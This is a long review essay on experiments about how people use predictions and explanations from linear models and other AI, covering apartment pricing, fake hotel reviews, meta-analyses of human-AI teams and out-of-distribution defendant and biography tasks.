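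People had to estimate every price before seeing the model because of a pilot result. In the pilot, they saw the model after estimating each apartment's price, and those shown two weights soon made first estimates closer to predictions they had not yet seen, apparently because they had learned the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot. People can therefore learn a rule from visible weights and use it on their own, which would improve their estimates for ordinary apartments but worsen them for a three-bathroom one.

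In the third experiment, people who saw the weights corrected the two unusual predictions about as well as people who didn't. One of two reasons the researchers suggested for this change from the first two experiments was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the earlier experiments, people gave their final estimate with their guess of the model's prediction still on screen. People who saw the weights had guessed high for the three-bathroom apartment, while the others had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout. In the third experiment, people saw their own first estimate instead.

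The other suggested reason was information overload. A screen full of weights might keep people from noticing that an apartment was unusual, whereas people who had already priced it themselves would have examined it carefully.

### Warnings about unusual apartments

The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation on 800 people. It used only the two-feature model, and participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, so no such guess could anchor them. The researchers showed half the participants a message above each unusual apartment, pointing out its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. They reused the invented apartment and added a more extreme one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The table gives people's average estimates in millions of dollars.

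| What people saw | 726 square feet (model: 1.5) | 350 square feet (model: 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights visible, no warning | 1.43 | 1.03 |
| Weights hidden, no warning | 1.32 | 0.92 |
| Weights visible, warning | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Weights hidden, warning | 1.27 | 0.84 |

Again, without a warning, people who saw the weights corrected the model's predictions less, by about $110,000 on each apartment. The warning removed this difference for the larger apartment and reduced it to $50,000 for the smaller one, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

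The results in the lower half of the table are less favorable to showing the weights than those in the upper half. People who had both the warning and the weights knew that the number of bathrooms was unusual and could see that the model added $350,000 for each bathroom. They still corrected the prediction no more than people who had only the warning. The corrections were also small. The average of $1.27 million for the larger apartment is above the price of all four real one-bedroom apartments of similar size.

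### Overload or false comfort

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues favour information overload as the explanation, meaning that the extra numbers draw attention away from the apartment, not that they strain people's memory. The results for people who saw eight weights, the most shown to any group, support this. They were the worst at predicting the model's output, followed it least on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments, and made the least accurate estimates. The difference in accuracy was small, at most $16,000 on apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average. Another possible explanation for this group's results is that the eight-feature model had a negative weight for the total number of rooms. The weight compensated for overlap with the other features, but it may have looked like an error and put people off.

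Information overload is a less convincing explanation for why people missed the model's mistakes. The fourth experiment used only two weights and a constant, which is little information to take in. If overload were the cause, people should also have corrected the mistakes less well when they saw eight weights than when they saw two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features.

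*Trust in AI* (2022) interprets the same experiments differently and suggests that a model that seems understandable can lull people into "a false sense of comfort". On this view, people notice the three bathrooms, see that the formula has counted them, and take the sum as a justification. A warning would help under either explanation, because it directs attention and casts doubt on the prediction.

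A newer experiment fits the comfort explanation better. In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman showed people one model as a score function, which adds up weights like a linear model, and as an equivalent set of logical rules. People relied more on the score function and made more serious errors with it. When the researchers made the score function look more complicated by replacing its whole-number weights with fractional ones, people behaved much as they did with the rules. If overload were the problem, the fractional weights should have made people do worse.

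In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) also compared an interpretable model with a black box. They defined overreliance as following a model's predictions more than a rational person would, given their prior beliefs and the available information. They found that interpretable models can lead people to overrely on predictions, and that the amount of overreliance differs between models that seem equally interpretable.

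The apartment experiments can't show why people stayed so close to a bad prediction, because the researchers recorded only what people answered. The researchers suggest using interviews and asking people to think aloud to find out.

### Who finds the mistake

A common argument for transparent models is that their errors are easy to catch. The apartment experiments support this for people who inspect a model before anyone uses it, with time and a reason to be suspicious. The researchers themselves found the model's weakness by reading its weights. They saw that bathrooms counted for a great deal whatever the rest of the apartment was like, and designed apartments to exploit this. They list such debugging among the good reasons for using clear models, along with checking that a model used in court doesn't depend on race.

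The participants estimated one price after another, and the model had mostly helped them until it made the error. Under these conditions, seeing the weights did not help them catch the error and often made them worse at catching it. The warning did help, and it doesn't depend on readable weights, since a separate program could flag unusual inputs to a deep model in the same way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest doing this, as well as asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the weights until someone asks to see them.

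It is unclear how far this extends to other models and users. All the evidence on mistakes comes from three apartments, two of them invented, and in every case the model overvalued bathrooms. People might more easily notice that a model leaves out an important factor than that it gives too much weight to a relevant one. The participants were also lay people with no financial reason to be careful. An estate agent who knows what bathrooms add to a price in Manhattan might have questioned the model's figure of $350,000.

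Interpretability tools may make even machine-learning practitioners less accurate. In a registered experiment with 119 practitioners, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, found that those with access to the tools spent about a fifth as long on the task and were 17 per cent less accurate about the data and the model. They attribute this to bounded rationality, the idea that people stop thinking once an answer seems good enough. The practitioners had to understand a model rather than price anything, so the comparison with pricing tasks is loose, but their haste seems to reflect false confidence more than information overload.

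### Later tests

The closest thing to an independent replication is *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), which also used housing prices and Mechanical Turk but gave its 796 participants a different task. They saw a bar chart of feature importance for each of two models, one trained on Airbnb listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and had to pick the model that would be more accurate in New York. Depending on the group, the bars showed the weights of a ridge regression, the weights of a lasso regression (which sets many weights to zero), SHAP values for a black-box model, or random numbers.

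| Source of the bars | Right choices, 19 numeric features (%) | Right choices, eight further features added (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge weights | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso weights | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |

Overall, real weights from a linear model were no more useful than random numbers. Ridge weights did best on the simpler data and worst on the data with extra features, most of which were categories split into yes-or-no columns. People shown random numbers still scored 60.2 per cent, so they could partly solve the task without any explanation. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants picked whichever model showed the smaller error on the example, which would have been right in six of the ten trials with the extra features.

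The number of features on screen varied from 1 to 19 and had no detectable effect on people's choices, although fewer visible features made a model easier to predict in the apartment experiments. Dinu and colleagues conclude that how well people can predict a model's output may be a poor measure of how well they can judge the model. Their study doesn't test whether people follow individual predictions, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding about bathrooms.

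*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) found a similar result for accuracy in medical referrals. It compared a readable scorecard, a black box with feature importances and a black box with no explanation, each of which was right on 80 per cent of the cases shown. People made more accurate referral decisions with any of the three than with no AI. The differences among the three were not significant, so people did about as well without an explanation as with the scorecard.

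In an experiment with a more complex system, a richer display raised people's scores but did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gave participants advice from an AI that combined several kinds of input and was right 75 per cent of the time. A correct response meant following the advice when it was right or overriding it when it was wrong. Participants responded correctly in 61.8 per cent of cases when they saw only the overall advice. With separate advice for each kind of input and explanations, the figure was 66.9 per cent. The improvement came from following the advice more often.

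A short calculation shows that this is possible. If people follow a share f of the advice regardless of whether it is right, they respond correctly in

0.75 × f + 0.25 × (1 − f)

of cases. Raising f from 74 to 84 per cent takes the result from 62 to 67 per cent, which is about the whole improvement. The same habit would be costly wherever the model is usually wrong, as it was for small apartments with too many bathrooms.

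## How far people with a linear model's help fall short of the model alone

People who estimated apartment prices with a model's help did worse than the model alone. The same happens with hotel reviews, where the shortfall is easier to analyze because each review has only two possible answers. Anyone who sees the prediction and decides wrongly has either rejected a correct prediction or accepted a wrong one.

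### Adding help one step at a time

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan compared nine groups of 80 people who judged reviews with different kinds of help from a linear SVM. They placed the kinds of help on a spectrum. At one end people decide entirely on their own, and at the other the model decides without them. These are the main results, in per cent, with the distance from the model's own accuracy in points:

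| What people saw | Accuracy | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1 | 35.9 |
| Prediction | 61.9 | 25.1 |
| Prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7 | 17.3 |
| Prediction and highlights | 72.5 | 14.5 |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6 | 12.4 |
| Linear model alone | 87.0 | – |

Three more groups saw an explanation without the prediction, which helped only slightly. The improvement over the review alone was statistically significant for highlights, whether in one shade of blue or several, but not for a pair of similar reviews (one deceptive and one genuine). Lai and Tan suspect that the small benefit of highlights came from the three practice reviews. One of these was a fake with "my" highlighted many times, and a participant later described looking for the same pattern.

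Showing people the model's prediction made much more difference, raising their accuracy by 10.8 points. The statement about the model's accuracy added another 12.7 points, and highlights added nearly as much as the statement. But the best group closed only about two thirds of the accuracy gap between people working alone and the model.

### What people make of a stated accuracy

Lai and Tan tested whether people used the stated accuracy of 87 per cent to decide how much to trust the model. They gave further groups the same predictions with a false figure of 70, 60 or 50 per cent. A model that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, yet people who read "50%" still followed it more than people who saw no figure. They also made significantly more accurate decisions, because the model was really right 87 per cent of the time.

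The effect disappeared when the screen explained that 50 per cent meant being correct 5 out of 10 times. People then followed the model about as often as they did without any figure. They seem to have taken the bare percentage mainly as a sign of authority, which probably also explains some of the benefit of showing the true figure.

Highlights can also make a prediction look better supported. A ninth group saw the prediction with the same number of highlighted words, chosen at random. These people agreed with the model on 73.4 per cent of reviews, significantly more than people who saw only the prediction. With real highlights, agreement was 78.7 per cent. Lai and Tan take the difference of 5.3 points (p < 0.001) as evidence that people got useful information from the weights, but random words could also have looked less convincing. To distinguish these explanations, we need to know which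 predictions people followed.

### Where the missing points go

Accuracy and agreement together contain the answer. With the model's accuracy m, the share r of its correct predictions that people follow and the share q of its wrong ones that they reject,

accuracy = m × r + (1 − m) × q

agreement = m × r + (1 − m) × (1 − q)

Adding the two lines removes q:

accuracy + agreement = 2 × m × r + (1 − m)

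For people who saw the prediction and highlights, accuracy was 0.725, agreement was 0.787 and m was 0.87. So m × r is (0.725 + 0.787 − 0.13)/2, or 0.691, and r is about 79 per cent. The remaining 0.034 of their accuracy came from rejecting wrong predictions, which makes q about 26 per cent. Out of every 100 reviews, then:

| | People followed the prediction | People rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (87 reviews) | 69.1 | 17.9 |
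| Model wrong (13 reviews) | 9.6 | 3.4 |

People lost 17.9 points by rejecting the model's correct predictions and gained 3.4 by rejecting its wrong ones, so with its help they fell 14.5 points short of the model alone.

The gap therefore comes mainly from under-reliance. People rejected about 18 correct predictions per 100 reviews, while the model made only 13 wrong ones. Even if people had caught all 13 errors and changed nothing else, their accuracy would have been 82.1 per cent, still below the model's.

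People also often over-relied on the model, accepting about three quarters of its wrong predictions. They lost 9.6 points this way compared with a perfect judge. But the model alone loses the same points, so over-reliance can't explain why people did worse than the model.

The figures also show how little people could tell good predictions from bad. Suppose someone follows 78.7 per cent of predictions, chosen at random without reading the reviews. That person would get

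0.87 × 0.787 + 0.13 × 0.213 = 0.712

or 71.2 per cent right. The participants, who did read the reviews and see the highlights, got 72.5. Nearly all of their improvement over people working alone came from following the model often, and only about one point came from choosing when to follow it.

Lai and Tan conclude more hopefully that people can "somewhat" identify when the model is right. In all five groups that saw a prediction, people followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the difference was significant in only two groups, and not in the group with real highlights. Such a difference could also arise without any insight into the model. Someone who ignored the model and judged 55 per cent of reviews correctly would agree with 55 per cent of its correct predictions and 45 per cent of its wrong ones.

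The same calculation can be done roughly for random highlights. Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate that random highlights added about 7 points, which puts that group's accuracy near 69 per cent. If so, people in the group followed about 74 per cent of the model's correct predictions and 67 per cent of its wrong ones. Real highlights raised these figures to 79 and 74 per cent. They seem to have made people more willing to follow the model in general, without helping them notice its mistakes.

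### When it pays to overrule the model

Rejecting a prediction pays only if the model is more likely to be wrong than right about that review. Before anyone reads the review, the odds that the model is wrong are 13 to 87, or about 0.15. A person who disagrees with the prediction provides some evidence against it. If the person is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, then

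odds that the model is wrong = (0.13/0.87) × p/(1 − p)

When a person with the 51.1 per cent accuracy of people working alone disagrees with the model, the odds that the model is wrong are 0.156, or a 13.5 per cent chance. The best of Ott and colleagues' three student judges got 61.9 per cent right, and that student's disagreement would raise the chance only to about 20 per cent. The odds reach 1 when p, the person's accuracy, is 0.87, so people should overrule the model on their own judgement only when they are more likely than the model to judge that review correctly.

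The participants' results fit this calculation. They rejected 21.3 predictions per 100 reviews, and 3.4 of those rejections (16 per cent) were correct.

Participants who saw highlights didn't know how accurate the model was, and they couldn't work it out because nobody learned the correct answers during the test, so it was reasonable for them to be cautious. But lack of information doesn't fully explain the shortfall. People who were told that the model was 87 per cent accurate still scored 12.4 points below it, so they must have rejected at least one in seven of its correct predictions.

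Participants had little financial reason to copy every prediction. Each correct answer earned a bonus of two cents, so doing so would have brought the average person in the highlights group about six cents more. Overconfidence doesn't explain much of the shortfall. At the end, participants guessed how many of their 20 answers were right, choosing from four ranges. About 40 per cent guessed too low and only 18 per cent too high.

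People may also have thought they were there to judge reviews, and felt that copying the model would defeat the purpose. Lai and Tan would have some sympathy with this, since they describe a trade-off between performance and human agency, and see it as a drawback when the model's influence grows at the expense of people's own judgement. They prefer highlights to the accuracy statement because highlights influence people less openly.

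Their experiment shows that a trade-off exists on this task, but also that accuracy is a limited measure. Someone could match the model's accuracy by copying every prediction, but they would understand nothing about fake reviews or the model, and would add nothing to what a computer can do alone. An explanation that raises accuracy from 62 to 72 per cent may have improved people's understanding or only led them to copy the model more often.

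### Training people beforehand

If people can't judge reviews well enough to know when to overrule the model, they might do better after learning what the model has learned. Lai, Liu and Tan tried to teach people this in two experiments, each with 480 new participants split into six groups.

The first experiment gave people no help during the test, so it measured what they had learned from a tutorial. One group read six guidelines, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives. Three groups studied ten reviews with the SVM's highlights. One group saw random reviews, another saw reviews that together covered many important words, and the third saw reviews that repeated important words at intervals (spaced repetition). A fifth group had both the guidelines and the spaced repetition, and the control group had no training.

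Every kind of training brought accuracy to around 60 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent in the control group, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the guidelines and for the random examples. The results did not support the researchers' predictions that carefully chosen examples would beat random ones and that guidelines and examples together would work best. Of the participants who had guidelines and examples together, 90 per cent found the training useful, but as a group they did not do significantly better than the control group (p = 0.10).

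The training may have asked people to remember too much. In the earlier interviews, all four students who had only the guidelines said there were too many to memorise, and participants wanted to be able to look at them while judging. So in the second experiment everyone had the combined tutorial, and most groups then had help during the test as well. The help grew in steps:

1. no help
2. unsigned highlights
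3. signed highlights
4. signed highlights and the prediction
5. the same, with the guidelines available
6. the same, with a statement that the model was about 86 per cent accurate

Unsigned highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. Signed highlights raised it to just above 70 per cent, and the groups with more help did not do significantly better. Being able to reread the guidelines, which the students had asked for, added little once people had signed highlights.

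That leaves people with assistance roughly 15 points below the SVM's 86.3 per cent. The gap was about the same in the 2019 experiment, where the only preparation was three practice reviews, though the comparison is loose because the two studies recruited different people. Lai, Liu and Tan conclude that training is useful mainly because people can then do well with signed highlights alone, without seeing the prediction. They count this as a gain in human agency. But signed highlights often reveal the prediction, so people may have been less independent than they appeared.

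The tutorial also never showed participants a mistake by the SVM, which may matter more than how much they could remember. The SVM happened to be right about all ten examples, as it usually is on its own training data, so participants got no practice at recognising its errors. They had good reason to trust it afterwards, yet many still rejected its correct predictions. The researchers list the failure to establish proper trust as one reason the tutorials helped so little, and suggest that future tutorials show the model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

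### The people who beat the model

Because averages can hide people who do much better, Lai, Liu and Tan counted how many participants got more of their 20 reviews right than the SVM did on the same 20. In the first experiment, 2 of 480 participants (0.4 per cent) beat the SVM. In the second, 26 of the 320 who were shown signed highlights (8.1 per cent) did. The researchers see this as a hopeful sign that people with AI could outperform AI alone.

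The 320 people come from four groups, three of which also saw the prediction, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of highlights. A more serious problem is that 20 reviews is a short test. The SVM typically makes fewer than three mistakes in 20 reviews. Someone who copied 19 of its predictions and rejected one at random would beat it if the rejected prediction was wrong, which would happen about 14 per cent of the time.

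Few participants followed the model that closely, but luck would have helped the others too. If all 320 had been equally skilled, following 80 per cent of the correct predictions and rejecting 27 per cent of the wrong ones, about 4 per cent would have beaten the model on 20 reviews, although none could do so in the long run. Those two rates are invented, but they give an accuracy of about 73 per cent, close to the real one. Real participants differ in how often they follow the model, and those who nearly always follow it have a better chance of a lucky win. Some of the 26 may have been skilled at spotting the SVM's mistakes, but the count can't show that any of them were. Giving the same 26 people a second set of reviews would have tested this.

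### What an explanation could add for an ideal reader

Both teams hoped that explanations would help people use the model better. Guo and colleagues used decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty, to ask how much any explanation could help at most. Their benchmark is an ideal reader who knows exactly how texts, predictions and correct answers are related, and always chooses the option with the best expected result.

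The argument that this reader gains nothing from an explanation on top of the text and the prediction takes three steps:

1. A computer calculates the explanation from the text and the prediction by a fixed procedure.
2. Take any rule for reaching a decision from the text, the prediction and the explanation. A reader who has only the text and the prediction can carry out the procedure, obtain the same explanation and apply the same rule. Every decision comes out the same, so having the explanation on screen can't make the best possible result better.
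3. It can't make the best result worse either, because an ideal reader is free to ignore it.

Guo and colleagues prove this with a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell that processing information can't make it more informative. The argument also covers random highlights, because chance adds no information about who wrote the review. An ideal reader also doesn't need the model's prediction if the text already contains everything the model used, which is true on this task because the SVM used only the words of the review.

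An explanation can help people who are rational but lack knowledge, although Guo and colleagues say that offering one assumes people are irrational. Someone who reasons perfectly but has never seen the 1,280 labelled reviews that trained the SVM doesn't know that "Chicago" is common in fake reviews, and could learn this from the word's large weight. The ideal reader has nothing to learn from the weights only because the definition grants them that knowledge from the start, and real readers don't have it.

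The result is still useful because it narrows down how an explanation can work. An explanation can teach people a pattern they didn't know, draw their attention to words they would have missed, or change how much they rely on the prediction, but it can't give them new evidence about a review they have already read.

### Three kinds of value

Guo and colleagues define three quantities that researchers can estimate for a given task. R stands for the accuracy of an ideal reader who has the information in brackets.

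- The theoretic value is R(text) − R(nothing but base rates). It measures how much there is to gain from telling one case from another, whichever explanation people see. Half of the hotel reviews are fake, so base rates alone give 50 per cent.
- The human-complementary value is R(text) − R(people's answers without the explanation). Here the ideal reader treats people's answers as clues and gets as much out of them as possible. What remains is information that people have not yet used.
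- The behavioural value is the accuracy of real people with the explanation minus their accuracy without it.

Researchers can use the first two to spot a problem before they run an expensive experiment. If people already use most of the information in a case, even an excellent explanation can't help them much.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed Lai and Tan's data alongside an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. People judged the book and beer reviews well without an explanation, and the explanations contained almost nothing that their answers didn't already reflect. The behavioural values were between −2 and +1 points. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, people's answers without an explanation captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value. Highlights and similar reviews on their own could have given an ideal reader 26 to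 39 per cent of what people had missed. The behavioural values were about 10 points for highlights and 8 for similar reviews.

The contrast fits the theory and supports the practice of testing explanations on tasks that people find hard. However, the estimate of what the text could provide may be too high. If people's answers were about 10 points better than guessing, and that is a fifth of what the text could provide, then an ideal reader would get nearly every hotel review right. No model in these studies comes close to that. Guo and colleagues group similar texts to prevent overfitting, but with only 320 test reviews, some may remain.

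They also describe the highlights as generated by LIME, but Lai and Tan chose the words by the absolute size of the SVM's weights. If this is only an error in the description, it doesn't affect the estimates. But if the reanalysis used newly computed LIME highlights, its estimates of the information in them are for highlights that no participant saw. The behavioural value of 10 points is unaffected in either case because it comes from people's recorded answers.

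Random highlights had a behavioural value of about 7 points, even though they contain no information from the weights. An instruction to copy every prediction would have had a value of about 25 points if people had obeyed it, well over twice that of the SVM's highlights. So a high behavioural value doesn't show that people used the information in an explanation. Researchers also need to report how often people followed correct predictions and how often they followed wrong ones.

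### The same shortfall in other experiments

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that hotel reviews are not an unusual case. It covers 370 comparisons from 74 papers (Guo, Ustun and Hullman cite the comparisons as 370 studies). It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a small correction. If participants' scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, a g of −0.2 means a loss of two points.

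On average, people with a model's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the model (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07). When the model was the better of the two, people with its help did worse than the model alone (g = −0.54), but when people were better, the combination beat both (g = +0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the model got 73 per cent right, people alone 55 and people with the model 69. On photographs of birds, the model also got 73 per cent right, but people alone got 81 and people with the model 90. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the model, which agrees with the calculation about overruling. A small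 assisted gap is not a goal in itself, since the hotel participants came within 4 points of their model but were less accurate than Lai and Tan's participants, who fell 14.5 points short of a better model.

One finding looks like bad news for linear models. In experiments with shallow models, the category that includes them, the combination fell well short of the better performer. With deep models, it roughly matched it. The values of g against three different standards show why this comparison can mislead:

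| Kind of model | Against people alone | Against the model alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | +0.58 | −0.32 | −0.59 |
| Deep | +0.60 | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Invented output (Wizard of Oz) | +0.82 | +0.55 | −0.15 |

People gained almost exactly as much from shallow models as from deep ones, but the two sets of experiments differ in how people with help compared with the model alone. With deep models, people with help usually beat the model, which suggests that many of these experiments used tasks people were already good at. Researchers seem to have picked shallow models for tasks where a model easily outperforms people, and on such tasks people with help can be expected to fall short whatever the type of model. The meta-analysis has too few experiments to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. It also isn't fully independent evidence, because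 its data include Lai, Liu and Tan's 2020 experiments.

Explanations made no detectable difference to the shortfall. The g against the better performer was −0.25 in experiments with an explanation and −0.21 in those without. The two averages come mostly from different experiments with different tasks, so explanations could help on one kind of task without the averages showing it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract the numbers. The agents found 1,955 comparisons in 420 papers, but only 171 of these included the AI's performance on its own. In those 171, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outliers reduced the gap to −0.20. The analysis left out simple predictive models, so a shortfall of this kind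 evidently doesn't require a linear model.

Two of the newer results are relevant to the hotel experiments. People gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation, a difference not found in 2024, and crowdworkers gained less than other people. Nearly all the evidence about hotel reviews comes from crowdworkers, so other users might gain more from the same screens. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both results as exploratory because they did not correct for the number of factors they tested and the experiments differ in many other ways.

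The combination also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work. In an example from the 2024 meta-analysis, by Hemmer and colleagues, a model classified the images for which it had higher confidence and passed the rest to a person. Together they got 84 per cent right, compared with 75 for the model alone and 67 for people alone. People in such a system don't have to decide whether to overrule the model, so they can't lower accuracy by rejecting correct predictions. A linear model would be easy to use in this way, since a score close to zero marks a case that is hard for it to classify. But on the hotel reviews, people given those cases would still perform at or near chance.

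## Whether unfamiliar cases or interactive weights close the gap

In the hotel-review experiments, researchers drew the test reviews at random from the same collection as the training reviews, which is about the easiest test a model can have. Participants also saw fixed highlights and couldn't check how the model's prediction would change if a word were removed. Either could help explain why people with a linear model's help did worse than the model alone. Liu and colleagues changed both conditions in their 2021 study of defendants and biographies.

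The researchers expected people to contribute more on out-of-distribution cases, which differ systematically from the training data. Models tend to be less accurate on such cases, while people might notice that a pattern no longer makes sense. The researchers also expected people to do better if they could question a model, since psychologists describe explaining as something people do in conversation.

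### Training on older defendants and testing on younger ones

Two of the three tasks concern defendants. The ICPSR data cover 40,551 people arrested between 1990 and 2009 and released before trial. Participants predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again before the trial or fail to appear in court. The COMPAS data cover 7,214 people, and participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third task, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five that a classifier often confused: psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor.

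For the ICPSR task, the researchers trained a linear SVM only on defendants aged 25 or over, then tested it on other defendants in that age group (in-distribution) and on defendants under 25 (out-of-distribution). For COMPAS, the cutoff was 26. For the biographies, they trained the SVM on texts of at least 281 characters, roughly 50 words, and tested it on shorter ones too. A linear model has only one weight for age, so the weight fitted to differences such as that between 30 and 50 also applied to the difference between 19 and 24.

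The researchers tried several ways of splitting the data and kept the one that reduced the model's accuracy the most. They then drew five random samples of test cases and again kept the one with the largest difference. This makes any effect on people easier to see but exaggerates how much worse a model would usually do on unfamiliar cases. It also guarantees part of the result, because people are more likely to catch up with the model on a sample where it does unusually badly.

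For each task, 1,296 crowdworkers each judged ten in-distribution and ten out-of-distribution cases. The researchers divided them at random into six groups of 216:

| Help during training | Help during the test |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

Static help consisted of the model's prediction and coloured features (all seven for a defendant, the top ten words for a biography). People trained on five or six examples, each followed by a quiz about which features counted for and against the prediction. Those who had no help at all saw only two examples. Two groups had the model's help in training but not in the test, because ideally people would learn enough from the model to manage without it.

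### People alone and the model alone

| Task | Cases | People alone (%) | Linear model (%) | Unassisted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICPSR | 25 and over | 60.9 | 68.4 | 7.5 |
| ICPSR | Under 25 | 55.9 | 55.0 | −0.9 |
| COMPAS | 26 and over | 60.0 | 65.5 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS | Under 26 | 54.5 | 56.1 | 1.6 |
| Biographies | Long | 63.5 | 84.1 | 20.6 |
| Biographies | Short | 68.4 | 76.6 | 8.2 |

The accuracy gap between the model and unassisted people shrank in every task, but for different reasons. On younger ICPSR defendants, the model's accuracy fell by 13.4 points and people's by only 5.0. On short biographies, the model's accuracy fell by 7.5 points while people's rose by 4.9.

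With in-distribution cases, people did significantly worse than the model in all six groups and all three tasks, as in earlier studies. They also did significantly worse in every group with short biographies. With younger defendants, they did about as well as the model. Four of the six ICPSR groups and one of the COMPAS groups did slightly better than the model, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The paper's introduction says that people with AI can "occasionally outperform AI" on such cases, but that claim is too strong because chance could easily produce these differences.

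The distance between people and the model was significantly smaller on out-of-distribution cases in nearly every group. The exception in the ICPSR task was the group with static training and no help in the test. (For COMPAS, the paper is inconsistent. Its text reports a significant change in all six groups, but a caption leaves out the people who had no help.)

Help from the model made no detectable difference to accuracy in either defendant task, for older or younger defendants, but in the hotel review task the prediction alone added more than 10 points. Each group made 2,160 judgements on each kind of case, so the experiment could have missed an improvement of two or three points but not one of 10. In the biographies task, help during the test improved accuracy, but training alone did not.

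### Whether people contribute more or the model gets worse

People could do as well as a model because they notice its mistakes, or because it makes more of them. To separate these possibilities, Liu and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the model. In the ICPSR task, agreement was about 10 percentage points lower for younger defendants than for older ones. Agreement with the model's wrong predictions was significantly lower in all six groups. The researchers conclude that people seem to recognise that the model is more likely to be wrong about younger defendants.

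But one of the six groups showed the same drop without ever seeing a prediction or an explanation. Those people can't have recognised anything about the model, so their agreement with it measures only how closely their own judgements happened to match its predictions.

The published results allow a rough reconstruction of what happened in that group. On older defendants, people tended to match the model's wrong predictions at least as often as its correct ones. If they matched both equally often, in a share a of cases, then their accuracy was

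0.684 × a + 0.316 × (1 − a) = 0.609

which makes a about 80 per cent. For younger defendants, agreement would then be about 70 per cent. Combined with the two accuracies, this gives the following picture for every 100 defendants, rounded to the nearest half:

| People working alone, ICPSR | 25 and over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both people and model right | 54.5 | 40.5 |
| Only the model right | 14 | 14.5 |
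| Only people right | 6.5 | 15.5 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 29.5 |

For older defendants, people and the model mostly made the same mistakes, probably because both used a person's record. People correctly judged only a fifth of the older defendants whom the model got wrong, but a third of the younger ones. If the share had stayed at a fifth, people would have been right in about 9 of the 45 cases that the model got wrong, instead of 15.5. So the model was less accurate for younger defendants, and people's answers also differed more from its predictions.

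People can differ from the model without having any insight into its mistakes. Someone who tossed a coin would be right in about half of the cases the model got wrong, and people's accuracy on younger defendants was not far above a coin's. But a coin would match the model's correct and wrong predictions equally often, on average. On the reconstructed figures, people matched about 74 per cent of the model's correct predictions for younger defendants and 66 per cent of its wrong ones. This difference is a small sign that people knew something the model didn't capture.

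In the biographies task, people in five of the six groups matched the model's correct predictions more often on short texts than on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people feel more confident when they have more text to read, and so overrule the model more often. Again, people who never saw a prediction showed the same pattern. They were more accurate on short biographies, which by itself would make them match more of the correct predictions.

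### Telling people which cases are unusual

Each participant saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases, and the researchers don't report telling anyone that the model's training data included no young defendants. A later study, *Warnings and Endorsements* by DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, suggests that both details matter. Participants adjusted an algorithm's predictions, and ideally would have changed them much more for cases unlike the training data. But people who saw a mixture adjusted both kinds by amounts that were too similar, and their final predictions were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible prediction than those of people who saw only one kind of case.

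A warning on unusual cases reduced this error by 35 per cent on average, and an endorsement of ordinary ones reduced it by 28 per cent. Together, they reduced it by 49 per cent. Liu and colleagues had similarly proposed showing people how closely a case resembles the training set. The result also fits the apartment experiments, in which a message about the number of bathrooms did more to correct bad predictions than visible weights did. Out-of-distribution cases may therefore offer people a better chance to contribute than the 2021 results suggest, if someone points them out. But DiSorbo and colleagues measured errors in numerical predictions, and a smaller error doesn't necessarily mean that people did better than the algorithm alone.

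### Editing a defendant to question the model

On the interactive screens, participants could read the weights and edit a defendant's profile or a biography to see whether the prediction changed. For biographies, they could also choose how many words to highlight and search for any word's weight.

Before the main experiment, 15 students tried the screens over Zoom while thinking aloud. They either hardly touched the interactive controls or played with them for a long time. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Another used the controls in the first few examples to find out where the prediction changed, then no longer felt a need for them. In response, the researchers added a demonstration video and a counter that reminded people to use the controls.

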